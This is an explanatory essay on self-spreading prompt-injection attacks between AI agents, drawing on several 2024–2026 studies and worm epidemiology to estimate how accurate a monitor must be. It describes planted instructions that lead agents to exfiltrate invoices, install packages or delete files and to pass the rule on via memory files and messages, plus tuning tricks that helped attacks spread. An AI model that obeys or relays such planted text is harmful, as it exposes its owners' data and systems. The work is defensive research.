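# Stopping attacks that spread between AI agents with imperfect detectors

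## What is a propagating attack, and where can a monitor catch it?

A propagating attack on AI agents is malicious content, usually plain text, that leads the agent reading it to pass it on to other agents. It spreads like a computer worm but doesn't need a software flaw, because the agents copy it themselves, using the tools and permissions their owners gave them. One defence is a monitor, a program that reads messages, files or an agent's actions and raises an alarm when something looks malicious. A monitor that misses some copies may still stop the spread, depending on how many it misses and where in the attack's path it sits.

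An agent is a language model that acts through tools, keeps some memory and exchanges messages or files with others. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) divides an agent into a profile that sets its role, a memory, a planning part that breaks a job into smaller ones, and an action part that carries out decisions. Of these, memory matters most here. An agent's short-term memory is its context, the text the model has in front of it during the current session. Its long-term memory outlasts the session and, in many products, is just a few text files that load again the next time the agent starts. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide up work and write to each other.

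Language models receive their instructions and their working material as one stream of text, and they do not reliably distinguish the two. This makes prompt injection possible. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes it as an attack in which a malicious instruction in an outside document overrides the user's request. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a recent case. The firm Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md, a text file that developers use to leave standing instructions for coding agents, on a customer's computer. The file targeted OpenAI's coding agent Codex and told it to install a malicious software package. In the firm's tests, Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package. An attack like this can do lasting harm to one machine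 without spreading, because the instructions tell the agent to install a package, not to copy the file.

An injection becomes a propagating attack when the agent that takes it up also reproduces it in something another agent will read. Lee and Tiwari tested attacks with and without this copying step. When agents saw only part of each other's messages, the attack without it had trouble getting past a second agent. Agents can reproduce an attack in more than one way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Morris II email worm, in which an email assistant stores an incoming message, later retrieves it as background for a reply, and copies its text into that reply. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas and goals that agents adopt in ordinary conversation and then urge on the next agent, often in their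 own words. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, relays a report by OpenAI that agents in its simulations copied an injection into their own emails and files, with no effect outside the simulation.

A propagating attack copies text between agents that already run with their owners' permission. It differs from worms that break into computers and copy software or models onto them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that works out a new attack for each machine it meets. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers worms that would carry a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from device to device.

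### One attack in a small office

A hypothetical building firm has four agents. The mail agent reads whatever arrives from outside, the planning agent keeps the calendar, the accounts agent pays suppliers, and the client agent writes to customers. Each has a memory file for its notes and a configuration file with its standing instructions, and both load at the start of every session. The agents message one another all day.

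The attack on this office will follow the cycle that Zha and Wang (2026) describe in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. An agent is exposed to the attack, stores it in a file, re-reads that file, and transmits the attack to the next agent, where it replicates. They ran the cycle on three open-source agent frameworks in closed test set-ups. In each, a single message from an ordinary account was enough to spread the attack through a chain of three agents without further human action. The preprint withholds the names of the frameworks and the text of the attacks while the frameworks' makers prepare fixes. It mostly marks steps as achieved without saying how often they succeeded, so it is better evidence for the order of events than for their frequency.

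On Monday the mail agent receives a quotation that appears to come from a supplier. The quotation includes instructions for any AI agent that reads it. The agent is to send copies of the firm's invoices to an outside address, keep this as a standing rule, and tell the agents it works with. When the mail agent opens the quotation, that counts as one exposure, which is a single occasion on which a clean agent reads the malicious content.

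A monitor on incoming mail can examine the quotation before the agent reads it. A check is one chance to detect an attack by examining a message, memory entry, file or agent. At this first check, the monitor has only the attack's original wording and the sender's address, because no agent has acted yet. Business mail is full of instructions, so a request to change a delivery address may be an attack or a routine request.

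The mail agent may well ignore the passage. The probability that one exposure infects the agent is the take rate, *a*. Forever's tests of a one-off attack give a rough idea of how much such probabilities vary. The probability was above 0.9 for the planted file with Codex, and about 0.5 for a different file that the firm's researchers wrote for Anthropic's Claude Code. Suppose the mail agent does take up the passage. It is now an infected agent, one that has taken up the malicious content and will pass it on.

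At this point a monitor can look at behaviour by checking the agent's tool calls and, where the developer records it, the reasoning the model wrote down before acting. If an agent asked to summarise a quotation opens the invoice folder, the monitor can spot a mismatch that no scan of incoming mail could show. But an infected agent may do nothing odd for hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure infection. They tried using the record of everything an agent had done, and also questioning agents afterwards, but both methods were noisy. In their experiment with a team of coding agents, they used the memory file instead. A second language model scored it from 0 to 3 for signs that the agent had adopted the idea, and only a 3 counted as infected.

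Next the mail agent writes the rule into its memory file. When the firm restarts its agents on Tuesday, Monday's context is gone, but the agent loads the file and has the rule again. In a second experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues wiped every agent's context between sessions, so an idea could last only in the agents' files. One of those was SOUL.md, whose text goes directly into the agent's standing instructions.

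A monitor on file writes can compare the file before and after. An edit to the mail agent's configuration stands out because nobody has a reason to change it on a normal day, but the memory file changes constantly, so one more line there is unremarkable. The line's wording may also be new if the agent has summarised the passage. The monitor can see a stranger's text become one of the agent's own rules, but to recognise this it needs a record of where the line came from. Zha and Wang propose that the system label everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as suspect, and not let the agent remove the label.

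Tuesday's loading of the file is another place for a check, and Zha and Wang treat it as the dangerous moment. Text in a file does nothing until an agent reads it while it still has the power to act. Their own defence uses outright blocks, placed according to the kind of file:

- the system locks configuration files against changes while agents are running;
- it stops suspect working files when an agent is about to re-read them with its riskier powers intact;
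- it admits entries to trusted memory only in a fixed format;
- after an agent has read outside text that it could not avoid reading, it withholds the riskier tools.

The researchers tested the blocks on only one framework. There, the blocks stopped every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated, and ordinary work continued, but they have not yet published how much the blocks slow the system. A monitor that only reads and raises alarms can run at the same points.

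At ten o'clock the mail agent sends the accounts agent the price from the quotation, with the rule attached. A monitor on outgoing messages can compare this text with what the sender has recently read. If an instruction that came from outside is now being sent to another agent, that is a sign of copying. A check on the first message could not detect this sign, because only one copy existed then. How well the comparison works depends on how faithfully agents copy. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of up to ten hops, in which many ideas lost their original content as agents retold them, but what was left kept spreading. Some of the versions that stayed intact did so by getting each agent to reproduce text word for word. Comparing wording should work best against those, and less well against ideas that each agent rephrases.

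The accounts agent now reads the message, which comes from a colleague. If it adopts the rule, the attack has made one hop, meaning it has spread from an infected agent to a new one. A monitor on the accounts agent's inbox can check the message again, though a second check may add little if the same program reads the same text. The hop also gives the attacker a new ability, since the accounts agent can pay bills and the mail agent could not. Zha and Wang demonstrated this kind of hop. An infected agent with few permissions passed the attack to one that could run commands on its machine, and the second agent carried out the attacker's actions.

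Not every attack passes through all of these places. When Zha and Wang took away the agents' permission to write files, the attack still spread but no longer survived a restart. When they took away messaging instead, it persisted but didn't spread. So a firm that watches only its memory files will miss a rule that passes from an incoming message to an outgoing one within a single session.

### Rates and responses

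The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that one check flags malicious content. If the firm's monitor flags 80 of every 100 messages that carry the attack, *d* is 0.8. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that one check flags harmless content. If *f* is 0.01 and the firm handles 500 harmless messages a day, it can expect about five false alarms daily. The two rates usually rise and fall together. Many detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold that triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless quotations.

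Both numbers depend on what the monitor is checking as well as on the monitor itself. A monitor that reaches 0.8 on whole emails may do much worse on a one-line memory entry, or on an attack unlike those its makers tested it with. And 0.8 is a rate per check, so we can't infer much about an outbreak from it without knowing how many checks the attack has to pass.

The firm's response to an alarm matters as much. Suppose the monitor flags the mail agent's message to the accounts agent. Filtering means blocking the flagged message and leaving its sender running. The accounts agent stays clean for now, but the mail agent still has the rule in its memory and will attach it to its next message, perhaps to the planning agent, and the monitor will have to catch that message too.

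Removal means the firm isolates the infected agent and cleans its memory and files. This ends the mail agent's part in the outbreak, but it is more disruptive. Somebody has to find everything the agent has written since Monday while incoming mail waits, and if the alarm was false, the firm has stopped a healthy agent unnecessarily. Cleaning the memory file may not be enough. In the Codex case that Help Net Security reports, the agent changed settings for the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command. In some of the coding-team runs by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infected agents added lines to a start-up script in their shared workspace.

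### One miss or many

A detection rate of 0.8 is poor protection against a one-off attack, because one attempt in five gets through and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

To travel five hops along a single line of agents, with one check at each hop, a propagating attack must evade detection five times in a row. If each check independently has a 20% chance of missing the attack, the probability of that is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000, which makes even a mediocre monitor look strong.

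But the attack can also branch. If an infected agent in a larger office writes to ten colleagues, two of the ten messages get through on average at the same detection rate. If both recipients take up the rule, each can write to ten more colleagues, and the outbreak can double at every hop even though the monitor catches four copies out of five. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rough threshold for this effect. If one encounter passes the idea on with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/*p* others. At *p* = 0.2, that is more than five.

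A spreading attack therefore gives the monitor many chances to catch it, but also has many chances to get through. Whether a monitor that misses some copies can still stop the spread depends on its detection rate, how many agents each infected agent reaches, how readily those agents take up the attack, and whether an alarm leads to filtering or removal. It also depends on whether the checks are independent, as the calculation above assumes. If the copies are all alike and the monitor has a blind spot for this attack, the fifth check will miss it for the same reason as the first.

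## How far do these attacks spread when no monitor is present?

The faster an attack spreads without a monitor, the better the monitor has to be. The usual measure of spread is the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. *R*₀ is its value when no monitor is running. If *R*₀ is 2, a monitor has to prevent more than half of all infections to make an outbreak shrink. If *R*₀ is below 1, outbreaks die out without a monitor.

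Few experimenters have measured *R*₀ directly. Most report the share of agents infected by the end of a run, or the chance that one meeting passes the attack on. We can't predict from either figure how far the same attack would spread in another system, because *R*₀ also depends on how often agents read each other's work, which researchers set themselves in an experiment.

### Copying along a line and through a town

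Lee and Tiwari ran their experiments in 2024 on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the experimental designs are still useful.

In the first experiment, the agents were arranged in a line. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the attack. Each later agent did a job such as summarising or editing on the previous agent's output. The experiment compared an attack that every agent was meant to copy onward with one that only got the first agent to repeat a command to the second.

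When all the agents could see the whole message history, copying raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. Data theft was an exception because it required a reading agent, a database agent and a coding agent to cooperate. In lines of more than three agents, data theft worked about 8% better without copying, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, since it stopped spreading if a single agent failed to pass it on.

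These results measure how well agents copy, but they can't show an outbreak growing, because each agent in a line has only one successor and can infect at most one other.

In the second experiment, the number of infected agents could grow. Lee and Tiwari put between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, infected one, and had the agents talk in random pairs. The attack reached everyone after an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 11 in the town of 50. Each agent talked to one other per turn, so the number of infected agents could at most double each turn, and even a perfect attack would have needed six turns to reach all 50. The researchers remark that the attack spread more efficiently in larger towns, relative to their size. Doubling alone would produce that pattern, because a town five times as large needs only two or three more doublings. The pattern therefore doesn't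 mean that agents in larger towns are easier to infect.

How far the attack spread depended heavily on the town's memory system. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved three memories, which the system chose by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the attack an average of 1.94, so agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection disappeared after three turns. The researchers then added a line to the attack that got the rating model to give it a 10, and this version spread through whole towns. The agents met just as often in both cases, but *R*₀ rose from below 1 to well above it because infected agents still retrieved the attack at their next meeting.

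### What survives a restart

In experiments published in August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL made it harder for an attack to persist. Their agents meet in a chain of brief pairings, and each agent gets ten turns before the system wipes both agents' context. The researchers divide each new batch of clean agents evenly among the infected agents, so the share of the batch that becomes infected estimates the probability that one meeting passes the attack on.

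Some of the attacks in this chain carried an ideology, and others asked for one of four actions: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly tagging a programmer's saved work, deleting files from a user's home directory, or running an installation script from an unknown source. For each attack, a language model wrote variations over as many as 14 generations, and the researchers kept those that spread best over two hops. The resulting figures therefore describe the best attacks found by a deliberate search and are a poor guide to how far an average injection would spread.

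The first agent in each chain had an identity file, SOUL.md, that contained only the attack, and it infected its partner in 61% of meetings. How often later agents passed on the attack depended largely on where they had saved it. In 88% of infections, the agent saved the attack in SOUL.md, and these agents passed it on in 55% of their meetings. In the other 12%, the agent saved it in an ordinary file, and these agents passed it on in 17% of their meetings.

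Most of the difference came from the infected agent rather than from extra resistance in its partner. Agents with the attack in an ordinary file failed to pass it on in 68% of meetings, compared with 23% for those with the attack in SOUL.md. Unlike with SOUL.md, the agent has to open an ordinary file and take it seriously, and it often didn't after a restart.

The researchers' rule is that an attack grows once agents meet more than 1/*p* others. Two meetings per infected agent would be enough if the attack were in the identity file, and about six if it were in an ordinary file. The rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level along the chain, as sustained growth requires. But the researchers fixed the number of meetings themselves, so the chain measures how contagious the attack is per meeting and does not determine *R*₀.

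### Which agents take up the attack

The same team's other experiment used six coding agents in a shared workspace, with 30 turns each. One agent was infected from the start and could only message the others about an ideology. The ideology of AI dominance over humans spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread among both Haiku and Gemini agents.

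Harmful content seems to lower the take rate, though a determined attacker can sometimes get around this. In the chain of meetings, openly harmful ideologies never spread among Haiku agents, but all four action attacks did. The usual search failed to find a version of the deletion attack that Haiku agents would spread, but a second search with a more capable model found one that presented the deletion as useful. An attack meant to steal secrets failed on Haiku after several attempts.

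More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 had resisted the AI-dominance ideology in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible as Haiku to the action attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly resisted these attacks, but less so when its identity file was blank. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the attack into its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent.

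Lee and Tiwari had already found that a model can seem resistant to an attack when it is just bad at carrying it out. Overall, GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o. But among failed attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the attack in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy, did nothing or made some other error. Copying badly also slows an outbreak, but that protection may disappear when the agent's owner upgrades the model.

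The spread also depended on who could message whom. In one version of the coding experiment, the infected agent could message only one teammate, who could message everyone else. Few attacks got past that second hop. When the infected agent could message the whole team, it did much of the infecting itself. It could have infected all five teammates without any of them infecting anyone else, so a fully infected team of six is weak evidence that the attack would keep spreading in a larger group.

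Papadopoulos and colleagues also varied what the agents in the chain were doing. Idle agents with a blank identity file were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents focused on their project files and did not pass the attack on. Describing the contact as a social network made agents more suspicious, and infections fell substantially. The standard version of the experiment therefore favored the attacker. Agents started with little to do, were already connected to an infected partner, had ten turns to talk, and could rewrite their own standing instructions.

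Adding a short paragraph to SOUL.md removed nearly all of this advantage. In it, the researchers warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and told each agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. With this warning in place, the action attacks stopped spreading. The researchers then reran the search against Haiku agents that had the warning. They tried more than 150 attacks over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop. In many meetings, the warned agent even persuaded its infected partner to clean out its own identity file.

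This result is impressive for a one-paragraph warning that the researchers wrote in one go, but they tested it against a narrow range of attacks. They searched for ways around the warning on only one model, and the search tended to produce attacks with explicit copying instructions, which agents are warned to look for. The researchers say that an attack might get through if it included a jailbreak, a technique for making a model ignore its standing instructions.

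Lee and Tiwari's earlier defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the receiving agent can tell it didn't come from the user. Used alone, it cut the attack's success rate by only 5%, perhaps because the tag identifies the sender but doesn't specify what to refuse. Combined with "marking", which adds a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's, it stopped every attack in the test. Combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, it let 3% through. All of these attacks were handwritten, and the researchers expected automated ones to succeed more often.

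The warning and the tag lower the take rate, so there is less for a monitor to catch. They are not monitors themselves, because they don't raise an alarm.

### Spread through shared files

In the experiments so far, agents could talk to each other. The same was true in AgentWorm, another recent attack, which spreads through group messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulates people whose private assistants cannot communicate with each other, so an attack can spread only when people exchange files. One person's assistant reads an infected report and saves the attack in its memory. Days later, it writes the attack into an unrelated document, which a colleague asks a different assistant to read.

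In the main version of the attack, the attacker runs a server, which the researchers call an endpoint. An infected assistant uploads each file it writes, and the server returns the file with a complete, fresh copy of the attack inside. The assistant needs to retain only the attacker's goal and a short instruction to use the server. Without the server, any omission or rewording by the assistant would carry over into the next copy.

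The researchers argue that the assistant still does the replicating, because its draft already contains the goal and the upload instruction before the server receives it, and their logs support this. But the server repairs damage at every hop, and the researchers acknowledge that their main figures don't measure what assistants can reproduce unaided. The attacker also gets users' files, since 96–100% of infected assistants uploaded at least one. The attack visibly depends on one outside address, so a firm that blocks uploads to unapproved hosts would stop this version.

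The main tests covered 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, in settings from customer support to party planning. Each began with one infected file. Three further simulations each had 30 people, three infected files and up to 60 time steps, with at most eight tasks per step.

| Model | Assistants that took up the goal, small groups | Take rate on reading an infected file | Assistants that took up the goal, groups of 30 | Early *R* |
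|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 0.69 | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 0.76 | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.94 | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 1.00 | 90–100% | 1.6 |

All these figures count any assistant that adopted the attacker's goal. In the small groups, some of these assistants didn't keep the instructions for spreading it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants had the goal, but only 71% had both the goal and the instructions.

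An assistant that read an infected file usually adopted its goal, even with the most resistant of the four models. A shortage of infected files limited the attack's spread. Depending on the model, only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read contained the attack. Infected assistants often left the goal out of what they wrote, and those running Luna or Kimi included it only about half as often as those running the other two models.

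Infected assistants did not recover on their own. The researchers followed 1,473 of them for up to 15 time steps, and nearly all still had both the goal and the spreading instruction in memory. An assistant with a poisoned memory file can keep producing infected documents until somebody cleans the file.

In the larger simulations, assistants infected in the first 15 time steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. These averages are the closest available figures to a measured *R*₀. The average later fell below 1, as it must when a closed group runs out of clean assistants. The longest chain of infections, in a run with Kimi, had eight hops.

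I would not put much weight on the exact values, one might say, but that caution needs reasons, and the data supply several.

Each model's average is based on only 19 to 30 early infections. Kimi's average of 2.1 includes one assistant that infected 19 others, and without it the figure would be about 1.4. The researchers also designed the exchange of files so that outbreaks would neither die out nor take over trivially, and placed 65–80% of assistants within three hops of an initially infected one. An *R* above 1 is therefore partly a result of this design. In a real office where people share fewer files, *R*₀ could be below 1 even with the same assistants and take rates.

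Two other conditions favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model beforehand. Tuning took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in model fees for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and about $199 for Luna. For a long stretch of the Luna search, almost nothing reached a second hop. The researchers gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs, when about one run in five was reaching the second hop. The attack on Luna had been doing worse at the same stage, so this failure is weak evidence that Grok is immune.

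Dangerous goals spread less well than the mostly harmless mix used in the main tests. When the goal was to weaken a security control or leak data, for example, the share of runs that reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% for Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The attack also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. Across the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. In one DeepSeek run, one widely shared file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to infect made up 22 of the run's 30 infections. Luna was the exception, with no assistant infecting more than three others.

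The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps, and the middle half of cases fell between 7 and 16. This delay mostly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant something to do. It can't be converted into hours or days, but it means a defender in this setting would usually have some time to act before an infected assistant infected another.

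The researchers also tested a prompt-only version with no server, in which assistants had to carry and copy the whole attack themselves. They ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of the small groups. It infected 21% of assistants, counting only those that kept both the attack's goal and its instructions for spreading. It reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%. Assistants sometimes damaged the attack by rewording it, but more often they left it out. Infected assistants omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

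The server may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not among the models in the main tests. The prompt-only attack was also less polished, because a short search failed to improve on its starting version. The 21% is better read as a minimum for that model than as a limit on what attackers could achieve without a server.

### Outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak and would seem an ideal place for such an attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to 18 March 2026 for signs of one. They set aside a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, and used keywords to filter these for things such as requests to repost or to change an identity file. A language model then picked out about 2,000 posts, from some 400 accounts, that it judged were meant to spread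 themselves. Finally, the researchers looked for copies of these posts by searching for others with the same links, phrases or general meaning.

Some clusters of posts looked like outbreaks until researchers checked who was posting. In the most prominent cluster, posts invited agents to post in a particular forum and asked them to remember the invitation and repeat it in future posts. Seven accounts, posting at matching regular intervals, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents reposted the invitation, but the reposts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, so the attack had spread at most one hop beyond them.

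A would-be religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But other agents made fewer than ten posts containing its installation command, and some of its popularity may have come from human owners who found it amusing.

This is the best field evidence available, and it suggests an *R*₀ below 1 for the attempts on Moltbook. It covers only public posts, and the keyword filter would have missed attacks that contained no open request to be copied. A follow-up experiment suggests why the attempts failed. The researchers ran their search for contagious attacks on a local imitation of Moltbook, without success. Agents distrusted what they read on a social network, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and their own reposts weakened the message. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only after they added an installation script that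 overwrote the reading agent's identity file, so that ordinary software did the copying.

OpenAI's evidence comes from training. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. It sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trains it alongside a varied set of defending models, so that both sides improve. The self-copying injections that OpenAI reported in September 2026 emerged during this kind of adversarial training, which shows that an automated attacker can arrive at self-copying during training. *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that the injections included Slack messages that travelled over several hops. Its summary of OpenAI's report gives no infection rate, so the finding can't help to estimate *R*₀.

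The same training may also be lowering take rates. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red, fails on its hardest direct prompt injection benchmark one-sixth as often as OpenAI's leading model from four months earlier. This is the developer's own figure, and it measures only whether an injection works, which is just part of what an attack needs to spread.

Outbreaks may also have been absent so far because attackers have little need for attacks that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in today's agent teams, compromising one agent often gives access to the machine they all share, so there is little to gain from infecting the rest. On a network like Moltbook, an attacker can reach every agent by flooding the network with automated posts. The researchers expect propagating attacks to become more attractive as companies deploy specialised agents whose permissions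 an outsider can reach only by going through several other agents.

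## How good must a filter be to stop an outbreak?

To stop an outbreak, a filter has to catch enough copies of the attack to bring *R* below 1.

Suppose an infected agent sends the attack to *k* colleagues, and each of them reads it once. Each reader takes it up with probability *a*, so with no filter

*R*₀ = *k* × *a*.

Now the firm puts a filter in front of every inbox. The filter blocks each copy with probability *d*, and a share 1 − *d* of the copies still reach a reader. That leaves

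*R* = *k* × *a* × (1 − *d*) = *R*₀ × (1 − *d*).

*R* is below 1 when

*d* > 1 − 1/*R*₀.

If an infected agent writes to ten colleagues and the take rate is 0.3, meaning each copy that gets through has a 0.3 chance of infecting its reader, then *R*₀ is 3 and the filter must catch more than two-thirds of the copies to stop the outbreak. A filter that catches 80% lets through two of the ten copies on average, so *R* falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out.

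The same filter failed in the earlier example, where the outbreak doubled at every hop. Every agent that read the message took up the rule, so *R*₀ was 10 and the filter needed to catch more than 90%. The detection rate needed to stop an outbreak therefore depends on *R*₀, and anything that lowers *R*₀ reduces it. If a warning in the agents' standing instructions halved the take rate from 0.3 to 0.15, *R*₀ would fall to 1.5 and a filter that caught 34% would be enough.

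### A method from the study of computer viruses

*Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*, by Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM (1991), applied epidemic models to computer viruses, and *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) restated the models in plain terms. Each infected computer has some chance per day of infecting another, called the virus's birth rate, and some chance per day that its owner finds the virus and removes it, called the death rate. If the birth rate is higher than the death rate, the virus can spread widely, although it may die out early. If the death rate is higher, the virus may reach a few machines but will eventually disappear. Dividing the birth rate by the death rate gives *R*.

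The models helped explain a pattern in IBM's records, which covered several hundred thousand PCs over six years. By 1995 there were thousands of viruses for the DOS operating system, but fewer than 10% had turned up in a real incident. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White attributed this pattern partly to many viruses being below the threshold, as the attempts on Moltbook seem to have been.

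Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, modeled the spread of internet worms as a branching process, in which each infected machine independently infects a random number of others, drawn from the same probability distribution. The process is certain to die out if that number averages 1 or less, and otherwise it has some chance of growing without limit. Most worm models at the time tracked only the average number of infected machines. Averages work well once thousands of machines are infected, but at the start, when only a few are, chance has a large effect on how the outbreak develops.

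Sellke and colleagues studied worms that found victims by trying internet addresses at random. One of them, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in 2001. Only about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so the worm would have died out if no infected machine could try more than 11,930 addresses. Sellke and colleagues proposed limiting how many addresses each machine could contact over weeks or months, and taking any machine that reached the limit offline for a thorough check. This reduces *k* without a detector. In a month of traffic from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, the busiest one contacted about 4,000 addresses, so a limit of 5,000 would not have taken any of them offline.

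A limit on contacts would be much more restrictive in an office of agents, because a message in the running example succeeds three times in ten, while Code Red succeeded about once in 12,000 attempts. Without a filter, each agent would have to stop for a check after writing to three colleagues. With the 80% filter, each copy has a 0.06 chance of causing an infection, so an agent could write to 16 colleagues while keeping *R* below 1.

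### Below the threshold

When *R* is 0.6, the first infected agent infects 0.6 others on average. Those infect 0.36, who infect about 0.22, and so on. Counting the first agent, the average outbreak is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*),

which comes to 2.5 agents. Few outbreaks are that close to the average. If the ten contacts are independent, 54% of first infections lead to no others, while about 3% lead to outbreaks of more than ten agents.

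The table applies the same model to filters of different quality, with *k* = 10 and *a* = 0.3 throughout.

| Share of copies the filter catches | *R* | Chance that an outbreak from one agent dies out | Average outbreak size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3% | no limit |
| 50% | 1.5 | 37% | no limit |
| 60% | 1.2 | 66% | no limit |
| 68% | 0.96 | 100% | 25 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 100% | 10 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 100% | 4 |
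| 80% | 0.6 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 100% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 100% | 1.2 |

Just past the threshold, small improvements in the filter make outbreaks much smaller. Going from 68% to 70% cuts the average outbreak from 25 agents to 10, while going from 90% to 95% barely changes it. Relying on a detection rate from a small test is therefore risky. If a firm tries its filter on 100 malicious messages and it catches 80, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. In this office, the average outbreak would be seven or eight agents at the low end of that range and fewer than two at the high end.

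The formula gives the size of one outbreak from one starting point, or seed, and every new seed adds another outbreak. Suppose outsiders send the office 100 malicious emails in a day and the 80% filter checks those too. Twenty get through, six of the agents that read them take up the attack, and each of the six starts an outbreak that averages 2.5 agents. The firm ends up with about 15 infected agents that day, even though its filter is easily good enough to make each outbreak die out. If the emails keep arriving at the same rate, new infections will continue at a steady rate too.

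Chance can push an outbreak's total well above its average. For the Code Red worm, Sellke and colleagues calculated how far the infection would have spread from ten machines under a limit of 10,000 addresses per machine, which gives an *R* of 0.83. The average total is 58 machines, with a 95% chance of at most 150 and a 99% chance of fewer than 360. Their 1,000 simulations closely matched the theory. In one run, the worm infected about 300 machines before it died out, although fewer than 30 were active at once.

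Meeting the threshold also does not protect the first agent. An attack that sends invoices to an outsider does damage as soon as one agent obeys it, and lowering *R* only limits how many others do the same. A low *R* is more useful against an attack that must reach a particular agent to do harm, such as the one that can pay bills, because most outbreaks will end before they reach that agent.

### Above the threshold

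A filter that falls short of the threshold can still appear to work, because even when *R* is above 1, the first few infected agents may by chance infect no others.

To find the chance of this, let *s* be the probability that an outbreak started by one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the agent's ten contacts must come to nothing. A contact comes to nothing if the colleague isn't infected, or if the colleague is infected and the outbreak that follows from it dies out in turn. Write *q* for the chance that one copy gets past the filter and infects its reader, which is *a* × (1 − *d*). Then

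*s* = (1 − *q* + *q* × *s*)¹⁰.

The probability that an introduction dies out is the equation's smallest solution between 0 and 1. With no filter, it is 3%, so almost every introduction starts an outbreak. With a filter that catches half the copies, *R* is 1.5, and 37% of introductions still die out. With a filter that catches 60%, about two-thirds die out.

A firm with the 60% filter has a 28% chance of seeing three separate attacks in a row die out, and could wrongly conclude that its filter is good enough. If a determined attacker infects five agents separately, the chance that all five outbreaks die out is only 12%. Watching a few outbreaks end is therefore a poor way to tell whether *R* is below 1. Counting how many others each infected agent infects is better, though a small office may not have enough infections to count.

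"No limit" in the table describes the model, where there is always another clean agent to infect, but a real office eventually runs out of them. Growth can also be much slower than the doubling or tripling at each hop that the model predicts, because agents in the same team keep writing to colleagues that are already infected. White and colleagues found that a virus's growth could be roughly linear when people shared software mostly within local groups. Slower growth gives defenders more time but doesn't end the outbreak.

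### When a few agents do most of the spreading

So far every infected agent has had ten contacts. If instead nine agents in ten write to nobody and the tenth writes to 100 colleagues, the average is still ten, so *R*₀ is still 3 and the filter still has to catch 67%. But an attack that lands on a random agent now has a 90% chance of ending there, because that agent writes to nobody. If it lands on an agent with 100 contacts, it can infect 30 others in one step.

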